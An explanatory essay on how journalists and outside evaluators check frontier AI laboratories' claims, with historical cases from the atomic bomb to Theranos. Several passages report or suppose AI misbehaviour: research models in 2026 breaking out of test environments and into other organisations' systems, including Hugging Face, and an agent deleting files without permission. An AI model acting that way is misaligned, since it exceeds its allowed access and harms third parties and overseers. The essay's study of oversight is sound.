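# Journalists and other outsiders as witnesses to advanced AI research

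## How an outsider can check a laboratory's claim

AI companies regularly make public statements about systems that nobody outside the company can examine. A company may say that an experimental model is dangerous, that its newest product is safe to release, or that an accident during testing was minor. Customers, governments and the public must decide how far to believe it, usually with little evidence beyond the company's own account. Reporters, independent researchers and invited investigators have confirmed some of these statements and contested others, but their access to the evidence has varied widely.

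A frontier laboratory is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that trains the most capable AI models. An outside witness is a reporter, researcher or investigator who does not work for a laboratory but gives a public account of what happened at one. Some belong to third-party evaluators, organisations such as the nonprofit METR that test models or review companies' safety claims.

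Most of what outsiders want to see is stored text. An agent is an AI model that acts over many steps with tools such as a browser or a command line. A run is one attempt at a task, from start to finish, and its transcript records the instructions the model received, what it wrote and what it did. Many models also write out reasoning before they answer or act, but usually only the company can see this chain of thought. A misalignment incident is an event in which an AI system acts against its developer's intentions. The public normally learns about a model's tests and risks from its system card, a report that the company writes and publishes with the model.

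### What the company holds

In the summer of 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that research models had reached beyond their test environments and compromised other organisations' systems. In the *Science* article *Who checks what AI can do?*, Holz credited the companies with reporting this but pointed out that outsiders had no way to discover, reproduce or verify what had happened. Often the model involved has never gone on sale. Even when it has, only the company has the transcripts, the internal test results and the staff who remember the decisions.

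Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, listed what only the companies can see: logs of how people use a model, reports on safety incidents, the data and methods that shaped the model's behaviour, and internal measurements of its performance. From this list they inferred, but did not measure, that independent checking of safety claims is nearly impossible. They also collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from five companies and six American universities, of which 1,178 dealt with safety and reliability. Only 4% of the corporate papers and 6% of the academic ones took up high-stakes matters such as persuasion, misinformation or medical use. Either a lack of data or a lack of interest would explain these low shares.

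AI companies give some outsiders access to their models, but on their own terms. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for a system of outside audits, describes third-party access as dependent on the developer's discretion, often limited to sending prompts and reading the answers, and rarely available more than a few weeks before launch. For example, *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that the evaluator Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Money also limits outside testing. According to the Future of Life Institute, the standing programmes through which Anthropic and OpenAI supported outside safety researchers in 2025 typically offered about $1,000 of free use. In 2026, Axios reported in *The people testing AI for danger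 can't keep up* that rapidly rising computing costs and the pace of development were straining even the specialist testers.

Reporters are less well placed to check a claim. *The Investigative Agenda for Tech and AI Journalism*, from the Global Investigative Journalism Network, summarises a 2025 meeting of 100 journalists and experts. Participants named opaque systems, legal risk from rich companies, and unequal access to data and expertise among their main obstacles. There are also few reporters on the subject. *The Case for Journalism on AI*, a post from early 2025, cites an estimate that about 20 journalists worldwide covered AI full-time and roughly 100 part-time. The estimate came from the Tarbell Center, which trains AI reporters and so has some stake in the shortage, and the number has probably grown since.

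### Claims that evidence can reach

Some company statements are too vague for an outsider to check. In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) defined a verifiable claim as a falsifiable statement whose likelihood people can assess using evidence and arguments. Their examples of what developers might say include a promise to follow the data-usage rules the developer has specified and a promise to act in line with society's interests. An auditor with the rules and the access records could catch a breach of the first promise, but it is hard to think of any finding that would refute the second. Brundage and colleagues considered this vagueness perhaps the most serious obstacle to checking what developers say.

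Verifying a laboratory's claim can stop short of proving it. One scheme, borrowed from safety engineering, separates the claim, the evidence, and the argument that links the two. This lets a critic accept a company's test result and still reject what the company infers from it.

The problem of getting people to believe what few of them can see is much older than computing. *Seeing and Believing*, a chapter of Shapin and Schaffer's (1985) book on the origins of experimental science, describes how Robert Boyle dealt with it around 1660. His evidence came from an air pump, an expensive machine that was hard to work and often leaked. He performed experiments in front of witnesses, and he named the witnesses to the important ones and gave their qualifications. He published enough detail for others to repeat the trials, although by his own account very few managed to. He also wrote at length, with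 engravings of the machine and accounts of failed trials, so that readers could picture the experiments and accept the results almost as if they had been in the room.

Shapin and Schaffer call this last method virtual witnessing. They rank it above the other two because it has no limit on the number of witnesses, since anyone who can read can become one. Boyle's accounts of failed trials did much to persuade readers, because a man who reported them did not seem to be hiding inconvenient results. But as Shapin and Schaffer point out, his reports included only some of what might have affected an experiment, and no report can include everything.

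A frontier laboratory faces a severe form of Boyle's difficulty. A review of the book, *Steven Shapin and Simon Schaffer, Leviathan and the air-pump*, observes that confirmation becomes suspect when only one machine can produce the effect, or when copies work only for people who practised on the original. An unreleased model is a single machine in this sense. Its system card is a form of virtual witnessing, and a reader has reason to trust it roughly in proportion to how much detail it gives and how many failures it reports.

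The evidence an outsider needs in place of replication depends on the claim. Suppose people claim that an AI agent can delete files without permission, that it does so often, and that the company knew about the deletions before release. One authentic transcript is enough to show that the agent can do it. Showing that it does so often requires a count of all the runs, including those in which nothing happened, and some assurance about how the runs were picked. Showing that the company knew requires dated evidence from inside the company, which no test of the model can supply. In public argument, people tend to move from one claim to another, treating a single alarming transcript as evidence of frequent deletions and then of a cover-up.

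Outsiders can check a claim about ability without any access if the ability leaves behind a product that can be checked on its own. *AI systems are getting more powerful*, published by Tech Policy Press, describes an unreleased OpenAI model that solved ten open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. Its output included proofs that anyone can download and check by computer in minutes. But the proofs don't show how many other problems the model tried and failed to solve, so outsiders can't use them to determine how often it succeeds.

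### Five kinds of evidence

Documents are the best evidence of what a company knew. An internal memo, a contract or a test report can show what somebody had written down and when, and occasionally how a system works. GIJN's *AI Accountability Reporting Guide* describes how the Spanish outlet El Confidencial obtained the formula behind a system that Catalan prisons use to predict future crimes. The journalists could then see which factors raised a prisoner's score, and they reported that some were discriminatory or irrelevant. But a document can be forged, or it can be a genuine draft that nobody adopted. Whoever hands it over has also chosen it from among others. A memo may prove that a warning reached a manager without proving that the warning was correct. Official reports may also be redacted before publication, usually by the company under examination.

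Human sources can explain what a document meant and describe things that nobody wrote down. Boyle wanted a witness to know the matter and to report it faithfully, but a source may do one without the other. An engineer who built the system may have shares in the company, and a colleague who left in anger may have seen only part of the project. If the source is anonymous, the reader cannot judge either quality and has to trust that the reporter did.

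Contracts also reduce the number of potential witnesses. In June 2024 current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind published an open letter, which Computer Weekly covered in *AI firms can't be trusted to voluntarily share risk information*. They wrote that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from raising concerns with anyone except the companies that might be failing to address those concerns. They also wrote that ordinary whistleblower protection covers illegal acts, but no law yet regulated many of the risks that worried them. A non-disparagement agreement goes further and forbids a person to criticise the company even when the criticism reveals no secret. The people who speak under such contracts are disproportionately those with little to lose, and they may not be typical of the staff.

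Outsiders can avoid this dependence on insiders by running their own tests. GIJN describes how the outlet Rest of World analysed 3,000 pictures from the image generator Midjourney and found crude national stereotypes. The Philippine Center for Investigative Journalism collected thousands of price quotes from the ride-hailing app Grab and found that the app always added a surge fee meant only for hours of heavy traffic. Neither project needed the company's cooperation, and other people can repeat both. Each also produced a large sample that the company did not choose, which is necessary to support a claim about frequency.

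The same method reveals less about a frontier model. Charnock and colleagues note that testers who can use only the commercial product face safety filters, which hide what the underlying model could do, and usage limits, which can keep samples too small for firm conclusions. The likely error is a false negative, where the test misses a dangerous ability, so finding such an ability is stronger evidence than failing to find one. Testers have also feared bans or lawsuits for probing models without permission. More than 100 researchers with this concern asked AI companies for a legal safe harbour in an open letter, according to the Ukrainian news site Mezha, which relayed a 2024 Washington Post report.

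Public traces are the marks that an AI system leaves on computers its developer does not control, such as server logs, edit histories and messages on open sites. Their main advantage is that the developer cannot choose which of them survive. Outsiders used such records in September 2026 to uncover an incident on a German wiki. It is harder to establish which company's system, or which person, produced a trace. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, Hugging Face noticed the break-in and stopped it but could not tell whose agents were responsible. According to Tech Policy Press, OpenAI took another five days to trace the attack to a test of its own. Holz's statement that outsiders had no way to discover such events is therefore a little too strong, since Hugging Face did detect the break-in.

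The absence of traces is harder to interpret. *Missing data as data*, an article on statistical method, gives the example of burglary. If 99% of a town's residents report no burglaries, burglary there is at least rare, but if only 10% of residents respond and they report none, it could still be common. Public knowledge of AI incidents is closer to the second case, since a few companies report some of what they find and most organisations have never searched their logs for stray agents.

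Outsiders can often see unreleased models, complete transcripts and chains of thought only under the company's supervision. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) had this kind of access during the six days they spent at OpenAI's offices for *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Charnock and colleagues divide such access into model access, information and time, which a company can grant separately. With black-box access to the model, the evaluator sends inputs and reads outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal signals, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words, and white-box access lets the evaluator inspect the whole computation and retrain the model. Information includes details about training data and the company's own test results. The time allowed has ranged from none before release to more than 20 working days.

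How much an auditor gains from more access depends on the question. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small neural networks to simulate auditors. They varied how far each auditor could see into the model under audit, how many queries it could make, and how large it was. When the task was to estimate how differently a classifier treats two groups of people, more queries and more computing power helped more than seeing inside the model. In a second task, the developer sometimes cheated by reporting the model's response to a different input, and only auditors that could see inside the model had a good chance of catching this. The third task was to tell lies from honest replies in four openly available language models. The crucial gain came from access to a single hidden layer, one of the intermediate stages of the model's computation.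 When the auditor faced types of lie it had not trained on, more computing power helped, but deeper access did not always help.

That study used tiny classifiers and language models well short of the frontier, so the exact trade-offs may not carry over to more advanced systems. But its result on cheating bears directly on company claims. Outsiders can learn a good deal by prompting a model if they assume the company is honest, but to test that assumption they need more access to the model than that.

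### Embargoes, exclusives and conditions on access

Access usually comes with terms. Under an embargo, a reporter receives a document early and agrees not to publish before a set time. The reporter can then read a long system card before writing about it and, if the terms allow sharing it, consult experts. The company gets a burst of coverage when it wants it, most of it based on its own document. Under an exclusive, only one outlet gets the material. Its reporter may see much more than a press release contains, but competitors cannot check the story on the day it appears, and an outlet that hopes for another exclusive has a reason to soften its criticism. A story can be accurate under either arrangement, but readers need to know which one applied because it determined who could object.

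Evaluators work under contracts, and the main question is who controls their reports. OpenAI says in *Strengthening safety with external testing* that it supports assessors who publish after a review for confidentiality and accuracy. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) records similar terms for one set of pre-release tests. The evaluators could publish after company review and possible redaction, and the company gave its own summary of their findings.

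In September 2026, after several chief executives called for evaluators to work inside their companies, more than 100 researchers and organisation leaders signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They asked for evaluators to have full editorial control, the same access as senior staff who do comparable work, and protection from retaliation. They also asked for redaction to be limited in time and confined to a few critical interests, such as security, privacy and intellectual property.

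Citing two unnamed people, Reuters reported in *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* that as late as 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish, although both had publicly endorsed editorial independence the month before. Anthropic replied that this description did not fit all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before decide what to publish, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over full texts. Reuters had also seen a stricter contract that barred an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Such a clause can keep out information that readers need to judge the risk, if the company regards that information as a trade secret.

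The agreements that OpenAI signed with four evaluators in November 2026 show how specific the terms can become. Mother Jones (2026), in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all*, objected that OpenAI would select the staff whom Apollo Research could interview and could withhold information for reasons of security or intellectual property. The commentator thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quoted a less bleak account from Apollo. According to Apollo, OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential material, including evidence behind its conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what employees said only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. That last right is very valuable because it lets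 readers take the missing evidence into account.

An evaluator who wants to be invited back has a reason to please the laboratory, and no contract can remove it. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) makes this criticism of AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for independent evaluations. He gives the invented example of an evaluator who has a job offer from the company he is assessing, fears losing both the offer and future evaluations, and writes a favourable report. Bak-Coleman argues that the standard's check on employment misses pending offers and that none of its rules can deal with the promise of future access. A legal duty to admit auditors would weaken this incentive. According to *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (MINT Research, 2026), an Illinois law will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to undergo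 independent audits and publish summaries from January 2028, though the developers will still commission the auditors themselves.

### What small numbers can support

A selection effect is the distortion that arises when someone with a stake in the matter chooses which evidence others see. Leaks, exclusives, redactions and the choice of which runs to show can all produce one. Simple arithmetic helps an outsider judge how much a handful of runs or sources can prove, and how much selection can weaken that evidence.

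Suppose a company states that its agent deletes files without permission in at most 1% of runs, and an outsider watches 50 runs and sees no deletion. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no deletion in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For 50 runs, that chance is about 61% at a true rate of 1% and still about 8% at a true rate of 5%. It falls to the conventional threshold of 5% only when the true rate is near 6%, so the outsider's result is consistent with any rate up to about 6%. Medical researchers use a shortcut called the rule of three. If no event occurs in *n* trials, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval is about 3/*n*. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a paper on drug safety, describes the rule's use under regulatory requirements for side effects that never appeared in a trial. By the same rule, the outsider needs about 300 runs without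 a deletion to support the company's figure.

Even an honest company could easily fail this test. If the true rate were exactly 1%, the company's claim would be correct, but all 300 runs would be clean only about 5% of the time. A company can expect to pass only if its agent is much safer than it says.

Evidence against the claim takes much less work to gather. If deletions happened in 1% of runs, 50 runs would produce three or more only about 1.4% of the time. An outsider who sees three has good grounds to doubt the company, provided that the 50 runs resemble those the claim covered and that nobody selected them after seeing the results. A tester who ran ten batches of 50 and published only the worst would have three or more deletions to report about 13% of the time, even if the company was right.

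The calculations also assume that the tester notices every deletion. When a study reports no harm, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends asking how thorough the detection methods were, how many patients the researchers followed, and for how long. If the outsider's monitoring catches only half of all deletions, the true rate could still be as high as about 12% after 50 apparently clean runs.

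Demonstrations raise the opposite problem, because the audience sees only a single success. A system that succeeds one time in ten has a 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, chance of failing 20 times in a row. In the other 88% of cases, its developer has at least one good demonstration to show. The film is genuine and proves that the system can do the task, but a viewer who takes it as typical will greatly overestimate the system's reliability. A critic can make a model look worse than it is in the same way. If a model misbehaves in one run out of ten, 20 runs have the same 88% chance of producing at least one shocking transcript. In both cases, the audience doesn't know the number of attempts. Charnock and colleagues argue for lasting outside access to a fixed version of a model partly because others can then repeat the runs, and the developer cannot publish only the best.

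Human sources and documents seldom give outsiders anything to count, so outsiders rely on corroboration, which is support for a claim from a source that does not depend on the first one. Suppose a reader gives a 20% chance, or odds of one to four, to the claim that managers knew of the deletions before release. A source then says that they did know, and the reader judges that this source would be four times as likely to say so if it were true as if it were false. This multiplies the odds by four, making them even, or 50%. A second source of the same quality, with separate knowledge, multiplies them by four again, to four to one, or 80%. But if the second source only heard the story from the first, that source would repeat it whether or not it was true, so the reader should stay at 50%.

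Boyle argued for multiple witnesses by pointing to criminal courts, where one witness was not enough to convict a man of murder but two ordinarily were. A second witness adds support only if the two learned what they know independently. In coverage of AI, a shared origin is easy to miss. Several articles about a model's behaviour may all rely on one system card, and the unnamed insiders in two newspapers may be the same person. It helps to ask each source how they came to know. Two employees who sat through the same briefing can corroborate each other on what the speaker said, but they count as one source on whether the speaker was right.

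## Reporters and dangerous research before AI, 1945 to 2016

Reporters covered secret or dangerous research long before AI companies existed, and they relied on a few insiders to explain it. Four American cases left enough records to show how these reporters worked: the atomic bomb, the Army's chemical and biological weapons, the first experiments in genetic engineering, and the blood tests that the company Theranos sold. In each case the people in charge made public claims about safety or performance, and later evidence settled most of the disputes. The effect of the reporting is harder to establish, because officials, scientists or inspectors were usually working on the same problem.

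### The atomic bomb

The Manhattan Project, the secret programme that built the atomic bomb, admitted one reporter, William Laurence, who covered science for the *New York Times* and had been writing about atomic energy for years. His 1940 article "The Atom Gives Up" alarmed General Leslie Groves, who ran the project. According to the Nuclear Museum, Groves ordered in 1943 that anyone who borrowed the article from a library be reported to him. In April 1945 Groves asked the newspaper's managing editor to lend him Laurence. According to *The improbable William Laurence* (2015), a post on a blog about nuclear secrecy, the project's staff were by then discussing what to tell the public after the bomb's first use, a problem they called "Publicity".

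Laurence saw more than any other journalist. He toured the secret sites in Tennessee, Washington State and New Mexico, watched the first test explosion in July, and flew in an observation plane on the mission that bombed Nagasaki. He also wrote many of the press releases the War Department issued after Hiroshima, so newspapers across the country printed his work as official information. Government agencies he covered paid him, according to History News Network's *A Star Times Reporter was Paid by Government Agencies He Covered*. The nuclear historian Alex Wellerstein, quoted in Undark (2017), calls him "part huckster, part journalist".

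The arrangement let Laurence describe the factories and the test explosion vividly, which nobody outside the project could have done in 1945. But the Army cleared what he wrote, and when the argument turned to the bomb's effects on its victims, he depended on the people who had built it.

Wilfred Burchett, an Australian working for the London *Daily Express*, left Tokyo by train on 2 September 1945 to see the victims of the Hiroshima bombing, defying orders that no Westerner leave the capital (O'Hagan, *The Atomic Plague*, 2025). He entered Hiroshima alone early the next morning, the first Western journalist to reach the city after the bombing (Tanter, *Voice and Silence in the First Nuclear War*). At a hospital, doctors showed him people who had seemed unhurt after the explosion but were now dying. Their hair had fallen out, and they bled from the nose and mouth. The doctors had first taken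 this for general weakness and given vitamin injections, but the flesh rotted around the needle holes. In his dispatch, which Honest History's *Wilfred Burchett in Hiroshima* (2015) reprints in full, Burchett called the condition an atomic plague.

A group of American reporters arrived in Hiroshima by military plane, accompanied by a censor, while Burchett was finishing his story. He asked them to carry it to Tokyo, but they refused. He transmitted it to a colleague there, who got it past the censors, and the *Express* put it on the front page on 5 September. George Weller of the *Chicago Daily News* reached Nagasaki the next day and described similar deaths. He submitted his dispatches to the American censors, who never released them, and readers first saw them about sixty years later.

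The Army replied to Burchett within days. At a press conference in Tokyo, Groves's deputy, Thomas Farrell, denied that lingering radiation was making people ill and, by Burchett's account, told him he had fallen for Japanese propaganda. Groves then took about thirty reporters, including Laurence, to the test site in New Mexico to show that no dangerous radiation remained there. Laurence's front-page story appeared on 12 September, three days late because the military had to clear it, according to a critical account in Common Dreams (2004). Its headline said that the site contradicted "Tokyo tales" and that blast, not radiation, had done the harm. Laurence wrote that the symptoms the Japanese had first described "did not ring true".

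A nuclear explosion can irradiate people through the gamma rays and neutrons it gives off in the first moments, and through radioactive material that stays behind. Readings taken at the New Mexico test site eight weeks after the explosion there could measure only the radiation that remained, so they could not settle what was wrong with patients in Hiroshima. Most of the patients Burchett saw had received their dose from the initial burst. Groves was largely right that little radiation remained in Hiroshima, because the bomb had exploded high above the city. Burchett passed on a mistaken local belief that poisonous gas was still rising from the ground, but he was right that radiation was killing people who had survived the blast. Laurence's story gave American readers the opposite impression.

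Officials abandoned the denial fairly quickly. Before the end of 1945 Groves told Congress that death from radiation was "a very pleasant way to die". His description was false, but he had conceded that such deaths occurred. In June 1946 the US Strategic Bombing Survey, an official study of the air war, reported that medical investigators generally believed radiation had caused at least 15 to 20 per cent of the deaths.

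The *New Yorker* gave its entire issue of 31 August 1946 to John Hersey's article "Hiroshima". Hersey had gone to Japan that spring with the permission of the occupation authorities, and he followed six survivors from the morning of the explosion through the months of illness afterwards. Official reports already contained the medical facts about radiation sickness, but few people read them. The issue sold out, an American network broadcast readings of the article, and it soon became a book.

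Hersey's article also went through official review. Lesley Blume's history *Fallout* (2020) describes how the magazine submitted it to the War Department and Groves approved it with minor changes. But by then Hersey had chosen his witnesses, listened to them and built the article around their experience, whereas Groves had been able to choose what Laurence saw from the start.

Burchett's dispatch provoked the official campaign of denial. The public would probably have learned of the illness without it, because other reports were already arriving. The Conversation's *Atomic plague* notes that the *Daily Mail* also reported in early September that Japanese doctors were seeing about a hundred patients die each day from delayed effects. Without Burchett, British readers would have had a less vivid account, perhaps a few days later. Hersey changed the public argument more than he added to what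 the public knew. Henry Stimson, who had been Secretary of War in 1945, published a long defence of the bombing in *Harper's* in February 1947, partly in answer to Hersey and other critics, and the United States went on building and testing nuclear weapons.

### The Dugway sheep and biological weapons

On 13 March 1968 an Army jet sprayed the nerve agent VX over Dugway Proving Ground, a weapons range in the Utah desert. Within days thousands of sheep grazing outside the range were dead or dying. *Biological warfare*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology of a book on the American weapons programme, gives the number killed as 3,000, while other accounts give more than 6,000 killed or injured. Army spokesmen at first denied responsibility.

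Reporters could not enter the range or examine its records. They learned of the test about a week later, when the office of Senator Frank Moss of Utah released a Pentagon fact sheet that mentioned it. A federal health laboratory then found that residues from the sheep and their forage matched a sample of the agent that the Army supplied. The Army compensated the rancher without accepting blame. Thirty years later the *Salt Lake Tribune* reported on a 1970 Army study that had found VX in snow and grass from the area. The advocacy group Capital Research Center still disputes that the test killed the sheep, although it considers the episode the most important public event behind the end of the American biological weapons programme. The chemical evidence is much stronger than its objection, and the deaths began just after the unannounced test.

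Seymour Hersh was already investigating chemical and biological weapons when the sheep died. He had covered the Pentagon for the Associated Press and left in 1967, after its editors cut down his long investigation of these weapons. He took his findings to the *New Republic* and in 1968 published a book, *Chemical and Biological Warfare: America's Hidden Arsenal*. Officials presented the weapons as a deterrent and disclosed little else about them. Hersh got no tour, so he pieced the programme together from public records and interviews. He could describe its bases, university contracts and scale, but he had much less information about how well the weapons worked, because the results of the large field trials were secret.

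Press attention reached the White House through Congress. In February 1969 NBC broadcast a television report on chemical and biological weapons. Richard McCarthy, a congressman from New York, saw it, demanded a briefing from the Army and began to criticise the weapons programme in public. On 30 April the Secretary of Defense, Melvin Laird, asked for a government-wide review and warned that congressional inquiries would put growing pressure on the administration. The review began on 28 May, the date of a national security memorandum included in the Meselson Archive's *Nixon Biological Weapons Decision 1969*. In July the *Wall Street Journal* reported that a nerve agent leak at an American depot on Okinawa had injured more than twenty people.

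On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons entirely and limited biological research to defence. He also renounced the first use of lethal chemical weapons but kept a stockpile for retaliation. He excluded tear gas and herbicides, which American forces were using in Vietnam, from the new policy.

These terms make it hard to treat the sheep as the main cause. Nixon kept VX, a chemical weapon, but if he had been reacting mainly to Dugway, one might expect him to have restricted nerve agents most severely. Issues in Science and Technology raises this objection and finds another explanation more plausible. American planners feared that poorer hostile countries would adopt biological weapons as a cheap counter to the US nuclear arsenal. Secret American trials had shown that such weapons could kill on a huge scale, and a country that already had nuclear weapons gained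 little from publicizing this.

Scientists could also directly reach the people who wrote the policy. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, knew Nixon's national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, from Harvard, and had helped organise a petition against these weapons that about 5,000 scientists signed. The Meselson Archive lists a paper on the Geneva Protocol, the 1925 treaty against chemical and biological warfare, that circulated privately in September 1969, during the review. Nixon's science advisers also recommended giving up biological weapons.

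The case of toxins, the poisons that living things produce, best shows this quieter influence. Nixon's statement in November did not mention them, and members of Congress noticed. The paper "What Policy for Toxins?" circulated privately in January 1970, and in February Nixon extended the renunciation to cover toxins. The order of events does not prove that the paper persuaded anyone, but experts and legislators pursued this technical gap with little help from the press.

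Nixon's precise reasons remain uncertain. The publicity probably explains why the government reviewed these weapons in 1969 rather than years later, since Laird cited pressure from Congress when he asked for the review. It explains less of the outcome, because the military case for germ weapons was weak and a review at a quieter time might well have reached the same conclusion. The sheep deaths most clearly affected testing. In November 1969 Congress passed new restrictions on the open-air testing and transport of chemical and biological agents, which directly addressed what had gone wrong in Utah.

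### Asilomar

In the early 1970s, molecular biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some worried that a harmless gut bacterium might acquire genes that made it resistant to antibiotics or able to cause cancer. In July 1974 a committee led by Paul Berg of Stanford University asked scientists everywhere to suspend the riskiest experiments. About 150 people met at the Asilomar conference centre in California from 24 to 27 February 1975 to decide whether and how to resume the experiments. The organisers implicitly claimed that scientists could judge the danger and set adequate rules for their own work.

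The organizers of the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA invited 16 reporters, from publications including the *New York Times*, *Nature*, the *Wall Street Journal* and *Rolling Stone*. Fredrickson's *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991) records that all of them accepted the condition that they file nothing until the conference ended.

The condition was a compromise between the privacy these scientists were used to and the attention they had attracted. Concern about the new technique had first led to collective action at a Gordon Conference in 1973. Peterson's *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research* (2010) explains that participants in those meetings may not use what they hear without the speaker's permission, and that nobody may record the talks or publish the proceedings. Such secrecy was hard to defend by the time of Asilomar. Berg's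 committee had announced the moratorium at a press conference, newspapers had carried headlines about a ban on genetic research, and federal agencies were paying for the new meeting. Because reporters could attend but not publish during the week, scientists could change their minds without the press reporting it the next day. Fredrickson refers readers to John Lear's 1978 history, *Recombinant DNA: The Untold Story*, for details of the negotiations with the press.

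The organisers had planned to record the sessions for an archive, and on the first day the participants noticed that reporters had set up their own microphones. After a discussion, the participants reached a separate agreement on tape recording, which let the reporters use their recordings to prepare stories but not broadcast them. Because there were several recordings of the same session, it was hard to misquote a speaker or deny a quotation afterwards.

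The reporters saw experts disagree about matters that sounded much more settled in the final statement. On the second day one panel proposed a strict system for classifying experiments by risk. Ephraim Anderson, a British specialist in intestinal infections, asked its members to raise their hands if they had experience handling organisms that cause epidemics, and they had to admit they had too little. James Watson, who had signed the call for a moratorium, now wanted to end it, and Maxine Singer, one of the organisers, demanded to know what had changed in six months. Michael Rogers later reported these exchanges in *Rolling Stone*.

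Roger Dworkin, a law professor who spoke at the conference, described its last two days in *Science, Society, and the Expert Town Meeting* (1978). On Wednesday evening he told the scientists that they might be legally liable if their work injured someone. He thought this was elementary, but it shocked them. The people drafting the conference statement worked through most of the night, and several told him the next day that the legal session had strongly influenced it. Participants received the 2,500-word text at 8:30 on Thursday morning, began to discuss it at 9:00 and had to finish by noon. Speakers proposed amendments faster than people could write them down. The geneticist Joshua Lederberg complained that the organisers were railroading the group, a remark that appeared in the *Washington Post* on 9 March. Only four or five people voted against the statement.

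The reporters witnessed the debate and the vote, but a small group had written the text elsewhere during the night. The choice of participants and topics also limited what anyone in the room could report. The organisers excluded biological warfare and the genetic engineering of humans from the agenda, according to Grace in *The Asilomar Conference* (2015). Jonathan Beckwith, a biologist in the activist group Science for the People, could not attend, and the organisers turned down the junior colleague he suggested in his place. Science for the People sent an open letter calling for public participation, but the conference never formally discussed it.

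The new safety rules came too soon to be a result of newspaper stories. The conference ended on 27 February, and reporters were free to publish on the 28th. That same day, a new advisory committee of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) adopted the conference statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories. The NIH had been the conference's main sponsor and had created the committee at the request of Berg's group. The rules would very probably have been much the same with no reporters present.

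The reporters' presence may still have affected how the scientists behaved and how the public received the result. Dworkin lists press attention among the pressures on the participants to agree on something. Berg later told Grace that the large press contingent had kept the conference from looking like "a secretive meeting of scientists". He had an interest in remembering it that way, but the early coverage was respectful. Even so, city councils, state legislatures and committees of Congress soon took up the subject, as Victor McElheny, who covered the meeting for the *New York Times*, observed in the DNA Learning Center's *Asilomar as a poor model for the interaction of science and society*.

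Reporters at Asilomar could not have found out whether the experiments were dangerous, because the scientists did not know either. Participants at a 1977 conference concluded that the standard laboratory strain of the bacterium was very unlikely to become a dangerous germ, and the NIH substantially relaxed its rules from the end of 1978.

### Theranos

Theranos began selling blood tests to the public in late 2013, mainly through Walgreens pharmacies around Phoenix, Arizona. Its founder, Elizabeth Holmes, said the tests could be run on a few drops of blood from a fingertip, and investors valued the company at about $9 billion. Theranos had published almost nothing that other scientists could check. John Carreyrou of the *Wall Street Journal* said in MPR News' *On the 'Bad Blood' of Theranos* (2018) that directors and investors had seen the tests on sale at Walgreens and assumed Walgreens had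 examined the technology. He said Walgreens had not done so properly.

Carreyrou began his Theranos investigation in early 2015 with a tip from a blogger who covered the laboratory industry, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Don't believe the hype*. The blogger had not worked at Theranos and was passing on someone else's suspicion. Carreyrou's first major inside source was Adam Rosendorff, a former director of the company's laboratory, and Carreyrou then found other former employees. In an interview carried by Michigan Public (2022), he explained that two of them, Tyler Shultz and Erika Cheung, corroborated Rosendorff's account from their own work at the company.

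Together they described a company that rarely used its own device, the Edison. Theranos offered more than 240 tests, but one former senior employee told the *Journal* that it was using the Edison for only 15 of them at the end of 2014. For most of the rest, it used ordinary machines from other manufacturers. Shultz also said that the company tested its quality-control audit samples on commercial equipment instead of the Edison, which would mean that good audit results were no evidence that the device worked.

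On 11 April 2014 Shultz emailed Holmes to complain that Theranos had doctored research and ignored failed quality checks. Holmes forwarded the message to the company's president, Sunny Balwani, who belittled Shultz's grasp of mathematics and laboratory science in his reply, according to KFF Health News' *The Man Who First Blew The Whistle On Theranos*. The exchange showed that the company's leaders knew of his complaint eighteen months before the *Journal* published anything. Shultz had also written to New York State regulators under a false name, and they told him that the practice he described would break the rules on laboratory testing.

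Carreyrou went to Phoenix to look for evidence that did not come from insiders. He asked doctors about suspicious results and had his own blood tested by both Theranos and LabCorp, a large conventional laboratory. In *Bad Blood* (2018), he reports that Theranos marked four of his values as abnormal and LabCorp found all four normal. LabCorp found his cholesterol high, while Theranos called it desirable. A doctor who repeated the comparison on herself got a far larger discrepancy. Theranos measured her cortisol, a hormone, at less than 1 microgram per decilitre, low enough to suggest a serious disease of the adrenal glands, while LabCorp measured it at 18.8.

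Two people's blood tests could not establish how often Theranos was wrong. Even competent laboratories differ somewhat in their results, and Carreyrou had sought out doctors with complaints. On the day the *Journal* published its first story, 15 October 2015, Fortune (2015) fairly described the story's examples of unreliable results as anecdotal. Researchers from the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai in New York had meanwhile run a larger comparison without the company's help, sending 60 healthy volunteers to Theranos and to two conventional laboratories. In March 2016 they reported that Theranos marked results as outside the normal range 1.6 times as often as the conventional laboratories did. The discrepancy was real but much smaller than the cortisol result suggested.

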